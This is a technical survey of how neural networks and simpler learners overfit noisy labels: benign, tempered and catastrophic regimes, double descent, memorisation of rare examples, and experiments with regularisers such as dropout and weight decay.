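Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit. Let $R^*$ be the lowest error that any classifier could reach, and let there be $K$ equally common classes. Overfitting is

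- **benign** if the test error approaches $R^*$,
- **tempered** if it settles between $R^*$ and $1 - 1/K$,
- **catastrophic** if it approaches $1 - 1/K$, the error of random guessing.

In regression, where the output is a number, catastrophic means that the squared error grows without limit as the training set grows. Because these definitions describe how test error changes with training-set size, an experimenter has to train at several sizes and extrapolate to tell which regime a method is in.

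### Nearest neighbours with 20% of labels flipped

Suppose 20% of the training labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, and the training set is so large that an input and its nearest neighbours almost always have the same true label. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. For a training input, that example is the input itself, so the classifier reproduces every label, including the errors. For new inputs, it copies a flipped label 20% of the time, so its error against true labels is 20%.

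If the test labels are just as noisy, the classifier agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Its measured error is therefore 32%, or $2p(1-p)$ for a flip rate $p$. Even a perfect classifier would have a 20% error on such a test. More data does not reduce the classifier's error, because a closer neighbour is just as likely to have a wrong label, so the overfitting is tempered.

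A vote among several neighbours does much better. With $k$ voters, $k$ odd, the majority is wrong with probability

$$e_k = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j}\, 0.2^{\,j}\, 0.8^{\,k-j}$$

| Neighbours voting | Error against true labels | Error against noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 26.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 20.0% |

The vote of nine does not interpolate, though. A mislabelled training example supplies only one of the nine votes on its own label, so the vote repeats the error only if at least four of its eight neighbours are also mislabelled, which happens about 6% of the time.

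A hybrid classifier returns the stored label when an input exactly matches a training example and takes the vote of nine everywhere else. It fits every wrong label, yet its error on new inputs is 2%, because each stored error affects only one exact input. Mallinar and colleagues say that benign methods "fit the target function globally, yet fit the noise only locally". The nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, extends each wrong label to the whole region around its example.

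Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared a hybrid of this kind with four standard methods on simulated data. The training set had 4,096 examples with 15% of labels wrong on average, and all five methods fitted nearly every label. Test error exceeded the lowest possible error by 0.1 percentage points for the hybrid, 0.5 for a random forest (a vote of many decision trees), 6.4 for gradient boosting, 12.5 for nearest neighbour and 13.1 for a single decision tree.

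Nikolaou also proves that every interpolating method stores the same amount of information about the label noise, which is 0.72 bits per training example when 20% of binary labels are flipped. The methods differ in how much this stored noise affects their predictions on new inputs. A regulariser could therefore reduce the harm by preventing the network from fitting wrong labels or by keeping the effect of each fitted label local. Training error can show whether the network has fitted the wrong labels, but not how far their effects spread.

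### Hiding label errors in unimportant directions

Neural networks do not look up exact matches, but linear regression shows how weights can have a similar effect. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study a linear model with more weights than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, and they analyse the shortest one:

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y$$

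The rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and $y$ contains their noisy labels. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) restates the result that gradient descent started from zero weights converges to this solution.

Whether overfitting is benign depends on how the inputs vary. Let $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds

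$$\sigma^2 \left( \frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \right), \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k} v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k} v_i^2}$$

to the expected squared error on new inputs. The number $k^*$ counts the important, high-variance directions. More exactly, it is the smallest $k$ for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times $n$ times the largest of them. $R_k$ is the effective number of remaining directions, and equals their actual number if their variances are all the same. Overfitting is benign if there are few important directions compared with $n$ and far more than $n$ unimportant ones. The total variance, as a multiple of the largest, must also be small compared with $n$, or the model will not learn the true pattern well.

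Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. Both terms are then 0.01, so the noise adds only about 2% of its variance to the error on new inputs. The added error is small because each input's component in the small directions is almost at right angles to every other input's. This small component has a squared length of about 10, while its product with another input's is typically about 0.03. The model can fit an error of size 1 in one label by adding that input's small component, divided by 10, to the weights, which changes the prediction for a new input by only about 0.003. A thousand such changes with random signs add up to about 0.1, whose square is the 0.01 in the formula. With only 2,000 small directions, the small components overlap more relative to their length, and the added error is comparable to the noise.

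These conditions are demanding. If the variances are fixed and there are infinitely many directions, overfitting is benign only for a narrow range of decay rates close to $1/k$. A much wider range works if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that whether overfitting is benign can also depend strongly on whether the inputs are Gaussian, for example when training selects the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values.

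Mallinar and colleagues worked out what happens when the conditions fail in kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples and is equivalent to linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features. If the variances of these features fall as $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the overfitting is tempered, and the test error on noisy labels tends to $\alpha\sigma^2$ instead of the optimal $\sigma^2$. Much faster decay, as with the Gaussian kernel, makes the overfitting catastrophic. Any fixed positive L2 penalty makes the fit benign, although the model then no longer interpolates.

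For the kernel that describes infinitely wide ReLU networks, $\alpha = (d+1)/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. The excess error is therefore $\sigma^2/d$, or 10% of the noise variance for $d = 10$. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, which Mallinar and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Bartlett and colleagues note that the assumptions of their theorem fail even for very wide networks, so neither result shows how an ordinary trained network behaves.

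### Which regime networks fall into

Mallinar and colleagues trained Wide ResNets, a common type of image network, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They varied the share of flipped training labels and the size of the training set. The networks fitted all the training labels, and their test error rose with the share of flipped labels. As the training sets grew, the error levelled off above the optimum, as in the tempered regime. Across the classification experiments, the error against true labels seemed to approach the flip rate, as it does for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Similar networks trained to tell zeros from ones in SVHN came close to zero test error when the training set was large and training stopped at the best moment, even when a sizable share of the labels was wrong. The infinite-data limit is an extrapolation from datasets of moderate size.

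Input dimension may explain why overfitting is tempered in some settings and benign in others. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) study two-layer networks on a simple task where the right answer is always "+1" but a share $p$ of the training labels are "−1". They prove that when inputs are spread evenly along a line, the error against true labels stays between constant multiples of $p^5$ and $\sqrt{p}$ as the training set grows, however wide the network. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring training points that all have the wrong label. A network that fits such a run must give the wrong answer on at least one whole interval between two of the points. More data makes these intervals shorter but more numerous, so their total length does not shrink.

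Kornowski and colleagues prove that when the input dimension is high and grows with the training set, the error generally falls towards zero, exponentially fast in the dimension. Random inputs are then nearly at right angles to one another, much like the small components in the linear example. Their experiments show a gradual shift from tempered to benign overfitting at intermediate dimensions. The result also depends on the architecture, since networks without the usual constant term in each unit can overfit catastrophically.

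Mallinar and colleagues point out that most proofs of benign overfitting need more input dimensions than examples. These proofs do not cover CIFAR-10, which has far more training images than numbers per image. For regression with a constant share of corrupted labels, *Deep lifts* (2026) derives an error guarantee that also levels off, at a value proportional to that share.

In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) call overfitting benign if validation performance does not drop while the network fits more of its training data. By this weaker standard, a ResNet trained on the original CIFAR-10 labels for 200 epochs overfitted benignly. A larger ResNet trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs, instead of the usual 90, did not, because its validation loss reached its minimum midway through training and then rose.

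Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to label errors in ImageNet combined with only mild over-parameterisation. Their ImageNet network had about 10 parameters per training image, while a network of that size has about 200 per CIFAR-10 image. They prove a matching result for linear classifiers on two Gaussian clusters with a fixed ratio of parameters to examples. As the data grows, the interpolating classifier's error approaches zero if the labels are correct, but stays above a positive constant if a constant share of them are wrong. Even with those wrong labels, stopping training early would bring the error towards zero.

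The ImageNet comparison is weak evidence by itself, because growing confidence alone can raise validation loss and the two datasets differ in much besides label quality. The control experiments are more convincing because they measured accuracy. When Wen and colleagues flipped 10% to 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply during training. With 20% flipped, wider networks reached nearly the same best accuracy as narrower ones, but their accuracy fell less by the end of training.

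More recent experiments found no such loss in large, deep networks. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs and 1,400 images of automobiles with random labels. In small or shallow networks, the error on new images of cats and dogs eventually rose as training fitted the automobile labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their lowest error only after fitting every random label. The result was similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs, so the difference in appearance between automobiles and the test images does not seem to explain it.

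This conflicts with the view that early stopping is generally needed under label noise, but it fits Wen and colleagues' finding that wider networks lose less. It does not show that the overfitting was benign in Mallinar and colleagues' sense, because a network can perform best at the end of training and still make more errors than it would have with correct labels.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová explain how this is possible in kernel regression. In their high-dimensional model, the similarity between examples has two parts. One, of strength $\mu_1^2$, carries the rule that examples share. The other, of strength $\mu_\star^2$, links each example only to itself, so it can store an individual label without affecting others. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

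$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[ \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1 \right]^{-1/2}$$

For 20% random labels, the threshold is about 0.83. Above it, the shared part is so strong that fitting the random labels distorts the rule. At or below it, test error keeps falling until the model fits every label. Exactly at the threshold, the interpolating model has the lowest test error that any kernel of this kind reaches at any point in training. An L2 penalty adds to $\mu_\star^2$ in the condition, so a large enough penalty also removes the need to stop early. For the one kernel mapped in detail, early stopping helped by at most a few tenths of a percentage point. The theory does not explain how a deep network would learn a suitable similarity.

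### Double descent and the effect of width

Wen and colleagues' result suggests that overfitting is worst in networks only slightly larger than needed to fit the data. Double descent in linear regression shows this most clearly. With $p$ weights and $n$ examples whose inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds an expected error of $\sigma^2\, p/(n-p-1)$ when $p$ is below $n - 1$. When $p$ is above $n + 1$, it adds $\sigma^2\, n/(p-n-1)$ for the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly. For 100 examples, these formulas give the following values.

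| Number of weights | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ | 1.0 | 10 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With exactly as many weights as examples, only one weight vector fits all the labels, and it may have to be very long to fit every error. A small change in one label can then change predictions everywhere. With more weights, many solutions fit, and the shortest of them can fit the errors with small adjustments in many directions. The added error is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so label noise enlarges the peak. The table leaves out the error in learning the true pattern, which also depends on $p$.

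An L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ replaces $XX^\top$ in the formula for $\hat\theta$ with $XX^\top + \lambda I$. Near $p = n$, $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues close to zero, and inverting them makes the weights large. The penalty keeps every eigenvalue at $\lambda$ or above. In Nikolaou's experiments on synthetic and real data, a small penalty removed the peak in test error. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) credits Nakkiran and colleagues (2020) with showing that a penalty tuned separately for each width can eliminate it. In the model of Clarté and colleagues, however, calibration still had a peak.

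Xue and colleagues found that test loss can start rising again in very wide networks when noise is high relative to the number of examples. They analysed a two-layer linear network with a fixed random first layer, $d$ inputs and far more examples than inputs. The effect of noise depends on $\kappa = \sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n$ the number of examples. In their formula, noise adds $\kappa$ to the test loss at every width from $d$ upwards if there is no penalty. With a moderate fixed penalty ($\lambda = 0.1\,n/d$), it adds $0.62\kappa$ at width $d$, $0.84\kappa$ at width $2d$ and $0.98\kappa$ at width $10d$, because widening the network strengthens its features and a fixed penalty then has less effect. The other sources of error eventually shrink with width, so the total rises again only if $\kappa$ is large enough.

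A stronger penalty makes this final rise more visible, mainly because it lowers the error at moderate widths. Xue and colleagues held the penalty fixed across widths, so their finding is compatible with that of Nakkiran and colleagues, who retuned it at each width. In the linear model, increasing the penalty in proportion to the width would stop the noise contribution from rising in very wide networks.

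Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNets, each trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. Test loss followed an ordinary double descent with an L2 penalty of 0.0005, but rose again at large widths with a penalty of 0.001. More data reduced this final rise. On the full dataset with the weaker penalty, 30% class-dependent noise caused the rise, but 40% symmetric noise did not.

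### Why rare examples may need memorising

So far, a method that ignored every wrong label would have been ideal. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a method which memorises nothing would also lose accuracy on correctly labelled data. Feldman measures the memorisation of example $i$ by how much its presence in the training set $S$ raises the probability that the trained model $h$ reproduces its label:

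$$\text{mem}(i) = P\bigl[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S\bigr] - P\bigl[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained on } S \text{ without } i\bigr]$$

The argument starts from the long tail in image and text data. The class "bird" consists of many subgroups, such as particular species seen from particular angles, and most of them are rare. A training set of $n$ examples will contain many subgroups with only one example each. Some of these are so rare that they will hardly ever come up again. Others each make up about $1/n$ of all data, and a long-tailed distribution has enough of them to affect accuracy. A learning algorithm can't tell from a single example which kind of subgroup it comes from. If the example's label can't be predicted from the rest of the data, the algorithm has to memorise it or risk errors on the whole subgroup.

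Feldman proves that a model's expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of training examples that are the only ones from their subgroup and whose labels the model fails to fit. The factor $\tau_1$ depends only on the number of training examples, $n$, and the distribution of subgroup frequencies. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common subgroup is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subgroup, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error. An algorithm that could only guess among ten classes for these examples would have an expected error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%.

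Even when some labels are wrong, memorising a lone example remains the best policy if its observed label is still the most likely one, though the benefit is smaller when another label is nearly as likely. When the training set contains many similar, correctly labelled examples, memorising a mislabelled one is unnecessary and can do harm. The vote of nine neighbours handles this second case well, but it would also outvote a single correctly labelled photograph of a rare bird. A regulariser that blocked all memorisation would have the same drawback. Whether ordinary regularisers ever go that far has to be tested by experiment.

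The theorem assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subgroup. Feldman proves this for some linear classifiers in high dimensions and considers it likely for deep networks. As evidence that limiting memorisation lowers accuracy, Feldman cites results with differentially private training, which strictly limits any single example's influence on the model. Papernot and colleagues (2017) reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN with such training, against 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds random noise to the learning process, so limits on memorisation may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. Feldman's theory predicts that accuracy should fall most for rare subgroups, which agrees with experiments in which privacy and model compression reduced accuracy more for less frequent groups.

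## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

To test whether ordinary training fits wrong labels, researchers take a dataset with mostly correct labels, replace some or all of them at random, and train a network as usual. If the network then reproduces the wrong labels more often than it would by chance, it has memorised them.

### Random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images labels drawn at random from the ten classes. They trained five networks on these labels with the same learning rate schedule they had used for the correct labels, but without weight decay or random cropping. The networks fitted between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels but did no better than guessing on test images. The last two columns show test accuracy after training on the correct labels, also without cropping.

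| Network | Parameters | Random labels fitted | Test accuracy, no weight decay | Test accuracy, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 86.03% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 83.00% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 77.36% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 53.35% |
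| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 50.39% |

Inception could fit random labels with or without batch normalisation. On correct labels, batch normalisation added three to four percentage points of test accuracy, more than weight decay added to any of the five networks.

Fitting random labels took longer than fitting correct ones, but only by a small constant factor. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the labels, Inception still fitted the whole training set at every share they tried, and its test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. It also fitted images of pure random noise, and began to fit them sooner than photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of similar things, such as two cats, which a network must separate before it can give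 them different labels.

They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, using the full-size Inception V3 network. This time they also tried the regularisers on the random labels.

| Labels | Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| Correct | yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% |
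| Correct | no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| Correct | no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18% | 0.09% |

Without a regulariser, the network memorised about 1.22 million arbitrary labels. Weight decay reduced that by only about 95,000. It lowered training accuracy by 8.9 points on correct labels and 7.4 on random ones, so its effect was not specific to random labels. Adding dropout to weight decay unexpectedly increased memorisation compared with weight decay alone. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting and no run on random labels with dropout alone, so the difference may reflect how far training had progressed in each run rather than an effect of dropout.

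With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels on CIFAR-10 perfectly, but AlexNet failed to converge. AlexNet fitted 100% of the correct labels with the same weight decay, so in this network the effect of weight decay depended on whether the labels followed a pattern. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why AlexNet differed. Batch normalisation might explain why Inception could still fit the random labels, since it cancels weight decay's direct effect on the function, but the fully connected networks memorised them without batch normalisation.

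Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". They did not vary the strength of weight decay or dropout, so their tables support this only for the usual settings.

### Patterns first, wrong labels later

A network that can memorise everything may still learn real data in another way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for such a difference in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, as one would expect if the easy examples share simple patterns. When the inputs were random noise, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would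 produce.

They then randomised 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and fell as it fitted the rest. To track the complexity of what the network had learned, they measured the share of validation images whose predicted class would flip after an imperceptible change to the pixels. This share rose sharply as the network fitted the random labels. The network had evidently learned the general patterns first and then bent its decision boundaries around individual mislabelled images.

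In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed this sequence. They trained a fully connected network with 669,706 parameters on the 60,000 MNIST training digits for 200 epochs, without dropout or weight decay. They drew each wrong label from the nine incorrect classes. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when half the wrong labels are memorised | Final test accuracy | Wrong labels memorised at the end |
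|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 6 | 18 | 85.5% | 98% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 5 | 20 | 65.9% | 98% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4 | 21 | 43.0% | 97% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3 | 23 | 20.0% | 96% |

At epoch 5 with 40% noise, the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images. By epoch 200 it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, and its test error was 34%, a little below the noise rate. A nearest-neighbour classifier would have a similar error, and the result fits the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues describe.

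### What regularisers delay and what they prevent

Arpit and colleagues then tested whether regularisers affect the two stages differently. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones, varying dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, weight decay from 0 to 1, and the strength of several kinds of added noise. For each regulariser, they compared training accuracy on the random labels with the best validation accuracy on real data. A good regulariser would lower accuracy on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy.

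Dropout worked best, especially with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on inputs altered to mislead it. With a well-chosen dropout rate, the network memorised far fewer random labels and still did about as well on real images. These networks used batch normalisation throughout, so dropout's benefit was in addition to any from batch normalisation. However, Arpit and colleagues trained separate networks on real and random labels, so the experiment does not directly measure how much dropout helps when a training set contains both.

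This result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues because the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues used standard settings and trained until the network had fitted nearly everything, while Arpit and colleagues tuned the settings and compared networks after a limited number of epochs. Arpit and colleagues claim that regularisers "control the *speed* at which DNNs [deep neural networks] memorize". Even if a regulariser slows memorisation severalfold, a network can still memorise all its training data if training lasts long enough.

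Training length therefore strongly affects what an experiment appears to show. In the MNIST runs with 40% noise, the network had memorised 10% of the wrong labels by epoch 12 and 90% by about epoch 45. If a regulariser tripled those times, it would seem to have almost abolished memorisation in a study that stopped at epoch 30, but to have made little difference in one that stopped at epoch 200.

The dropout rate determines whether dropout prevents a network from memorising wrong labels or only delays it. At a low rate, a large network can store a wrong label in so many units that most thinned copies of the network still reproduce it, and with enough training it will. At a rate of 0.9, a copy retains a tenth of the units in each affected layer. The general pattern may survive in such a copy because many units contribute to it, but a detail particular to one image probably does not. Dropout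 could then prevent memorisation, but it would also begin to erase patterns that only a few units carry. Arpit and colleagues did not train long enough at each rate to show whether dropout prevented memorisation or only delayed it.

Strength matters just as much for weight decay. In the MNIST study, a weight decay of 0.0001 barely helped. Averaged over noise rates from 20% to 80%, test accuracy fell from its peak by 39.5 points with the decay and by 40.3 points without it. The decay did make the network's predictions somewhat less confident, which is consistent with the theory of logit growth. But a much larger experiment on ImageNet showed that weight decay can prevent nearly all memorisation of wrong labels.

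### Reading memorisation from a network trained on correct labels

The ImageNet experiment grew out of a different way of measuring memorisation. Training on random labels shows how much a network could memorise, but not how much it memorises when learning a real task. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, Becker and Risse (2024) gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, a random label as well as its real one. They trained the main network on the real labels only. A second set of output layers, which they called random-label heads, were trained to predict the random labels from the main network's last activations. The heads' errors did not influence the main network.

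The heads reached nearly 100% accuracy. A single layer can do this only if the activations differ enough between images to identify each one, although the main task requires only the class. The heads' accuracy kept rising after the network had fitted all the real labels, so training kept making the activations more specific to each image. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing each lowered the heads' accuracy. Label smoothing trains the network towards, say, 90% probability for the given label instead of 100%, with the rest spread over the other classes.

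Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, simplified the method to one head and scaled it up to ImageNet with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. There were 100,000 possible random labels, so guessing would be right 0.001% of the time. By the end of training the head was right about 70% of the time, even though the standard training recipe included weight decay. The head failed when they attached it to an untrained network, so training had made the activations image-specific.

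They then added 10% wrong labels to ImageNet and varied each regulariser. All three improved test accuracy and lowered the accuracy of the random-label head and the share of wrong labels the network reproduced. Raising the weight decay brought the last two measures close to 0%. This is a counterexample to the claim that weight decay cannot prevent a large network from fitting wrong labels. The result does not show that default settings are enough. The transformer also saw each image at most 90 times, compared with 200 times per digit for the MNIST network.

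The head's measure of memorisation differs somewhat from Feldman's, which depends on whether the network could have predicted an example's label without training on it. On CIFAR-100, Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the two measures across individual images. An image can leave a distinctive trace in the activations even when its label would have been easy to predict. The head is therefore better for comparing whole networks or regularisers than for finding mislabelled images.

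Becker and colleagues also used the head to suppress memorisation, by penalising the main network whenever the head succeeded. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%, and the gain was larger with added label noise. It lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100, where Becker and Risse had already found no benefit in 2024. Duplicate images shared between the training and test sets explain part of the drop, since memorising the training copy helps the network classify the test copy.

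Most of the difference seems to come from the number of examples per class. When Becker and colleagues trained on small subsets of ImageNet, suppression stopped helping, although the networks memorised more. On a version of ImageNet with some rare classes, a network with suppressed memorisation failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, as Feldman's theory of rare subgroups predicts. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the last layer, image-specific information increased in several earlier layers, so a low score at one layer does not prove that the whole network has stopped memorising.

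### Arithmetic with 80% wrong labels

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, used a task with an exact rule because photographs make it hard to tell whether a network has learned a rule or a collection of useful regularities. The network receives two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and must give the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 113. They trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible pairs for 200,000 epochs, with up to 80% of the training labels replaced by wrong answers.

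Large networks fitted every label, right and wrong. Among networks big enough to do this, larger ones generally gave more correct answers on unseen pairs. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to fit the wrong labels. Networks below that size often gave the true answer even for mislabelled training pairs. Strong enough weight decay can therefore prevent a given network from memorising every label, and a larger network will need stronger weight decay.

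With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks' answers on unseen pairs were poor. Liu and Lu nevertheless found the correct rule inside the weights. In networks with squared activations, a known exact solution gives each hidden unit $m$ a wave of one frequency $\omega$ for each input:

$$u_a = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{113}\omega a + \alpha\right), \quad v_b = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{113}\omega b + \beta\right), \quad w_c = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{113}\omega c + \alpha + \beta\right)$$

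The unit computes $(u_a + v_b)^2$, which contains a wave in $a + b$. The output weight $w_c$ multiplies this by a wave in the candidate answer $c$. The two waves line up when $c$ is the correct remainder, and when the contributions of many units with different frequencies are summed, only the correct remainder gets a high total.

ReLU networks trained on the noisy data had learned nearly the same waves, overlaid with irregular components. When Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency of each unit, accuracy on unseen pairs rose to almost 100%, even at 80% noise. The networks had still learned the rule, but the removed components, which reproduced most of the wrong labels, had masked it.

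With 80% noise, the networks reached near-perfect accuracy only after filtering, and the filter depends on knowing beforehand that the rule consists of waves. A more general method, which selected whole units by the size of their weights, recovered much less. Nobody has a comparable filter for distinguishing cats from dogs.

Liu and Lu also report that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly earlier than correct ones, the opposite of what Arpit and colleagues found. They attribute this to using the whole training set for every step, which gives each example in the small mislabelled group more influence on the update. Modular addition may also be a special case, because networks typically learn its rule long after they have fitted the training set, so at first even the correct labels offer no simple pattern.

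Their evidence that the same happens on MNIST is weak. With 5% wrong labels, the network's predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first epoch, which was a single training step. A network that is wrong about 97% of the time would match about 10.8% of labels drawn from the nine incorrect classes (97% divided by nine) without memorising anything. By the second epoch, the predictions matched 6% of the wrong labels and 46% of the correct ones, which is consistent with the usual order, in which correct labels are learned first.

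### Measuring memorisation without a chance level

The MNIST example shows why counting the wrong labels that a network reproduces can mislead. Baygorrea and Gomes propose a measure that avoids the problem. Let $Y$ be the true class of an example, $\tilde{Y}$ its possibly wrong training label and $\hat{Y}$ the network's prediction. Their measure is

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{I(\hat{Y}; \tilde{Y} \mid Y)}{H(\tilde{Y} \mid Y)}$$

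The numerator is the information that the prediction gives about the training label to someone who already knows the true class. The denominator is the maximum possible value of the numerator, about 2.24 bits per example for ten classes and 40% uniform noise. In Nikolaou's analysis, every interpolating method must store all of this information. The measure is 0 when predictions do not depend on which labels were wrong, and 1 when the network has memorised them all.

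After 200 epochs with uniform wrong labels, the measure was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the training digits. On test digits with freshly drawn wrong labels, which the network could not have memorised, it was at most 0.03. The measure added little to a simple count. Baygorrea and Gomes found that its value was close to the minimum implied by the network's accuracy on correct and wrong training labels, and subtracting the chance level from the count removed most of the difference between the count and the measure. Both approaches require the true labels, so neither can be used to audit a dataset whose errors are unknown.

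### Regularisers on ordinary labels

Settings strong enough to limit memorisation may reduce accuracy on real data. Arpit and colleagues found little loss from well-tuned dropout on CIFAR-10, but Opperman and colleagues found a large one in their comparison across ten datasets. They scored networks by F1, which combines recall (the share of a class's examples that the network identifies) and precision (the share of its predictions for that class that are correct). A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. They ran each setting 15 times and added no wrong labels.

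| Dataset | No regulariser | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.477 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.810 | 0.644 |
| Sports balls | 0.224 | 0.099 |
| Liver cirrhosis (numeric) | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Gamma-ray telescope (numeric) | 0.861 | 0.867 |

Dropout helped slightly on numeric data but seriously reduced performance on most of the image datasets, even though Opperman and colleagues had tuned its rate for each dataset. In the convolutional layers they dropped whole feature maps rather than single units, and this harsher form of dropout may explain part of the reduction. Batch normalisation was the only one of their nine techniques that sometimes helped and never hurt, and it helped only on images. Their networks were small, and their CIFAR-10 baseline was well below the 86% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reached without any explicit regulariser, so dropout may not reduce performance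 by the same amount in better networks. The comparison does show that increasing dropout as a precaution against label errors can reduce ordinary performance.

### Uniform noise and human errors

Random relabelling is a strong way to establish cause because it changes only the labels and keeps the images, network and training procedure the same. It has shown conclusively that ordinary training can fit wrong labels on a very large scale. It is much less convincing as a model of real datasets. Completely random labels are a stress test, and even partial uniform noise lacks the regularities of human labelling errors, which depend on the class and the image.

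Small changes to the artificial noise alter the results. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew all the training labels from the nine incorrect classes, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Because the labels were never correct, the network learned to avoid the true digit. When they drew the labels from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%. Both procedures could be called "100% label noise", but only the second removes all information about the true class.

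They also tested systematic errors, where every wrong label was the next digit up, so that a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. With 40% of labels wrong, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for 21% of the mislabelled digits after one epoch, compared with 0.8% under uniform noise at the same rate. Nearly all of the 21% would be expected without memorisation, because the network also classified many correctly labelled 3s as 4s. Early in training, the network is much less resistant to errors that follow a pattern than to uniform noise.

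## Experiments with training methods made for wrong labels

The usual regularisers often only delay the memorisation of wrong labels, so researchers have developed training methods for noisy data. Song and colleagues reviewed 62 of them. To show the need for such methods, they trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, using data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation together. Its test accuracy stayed well below what the same network reached with the same regularisers and correct labels. No method could close that gap completely, because a training set with 40% wrong labels contains less information than a clean one.

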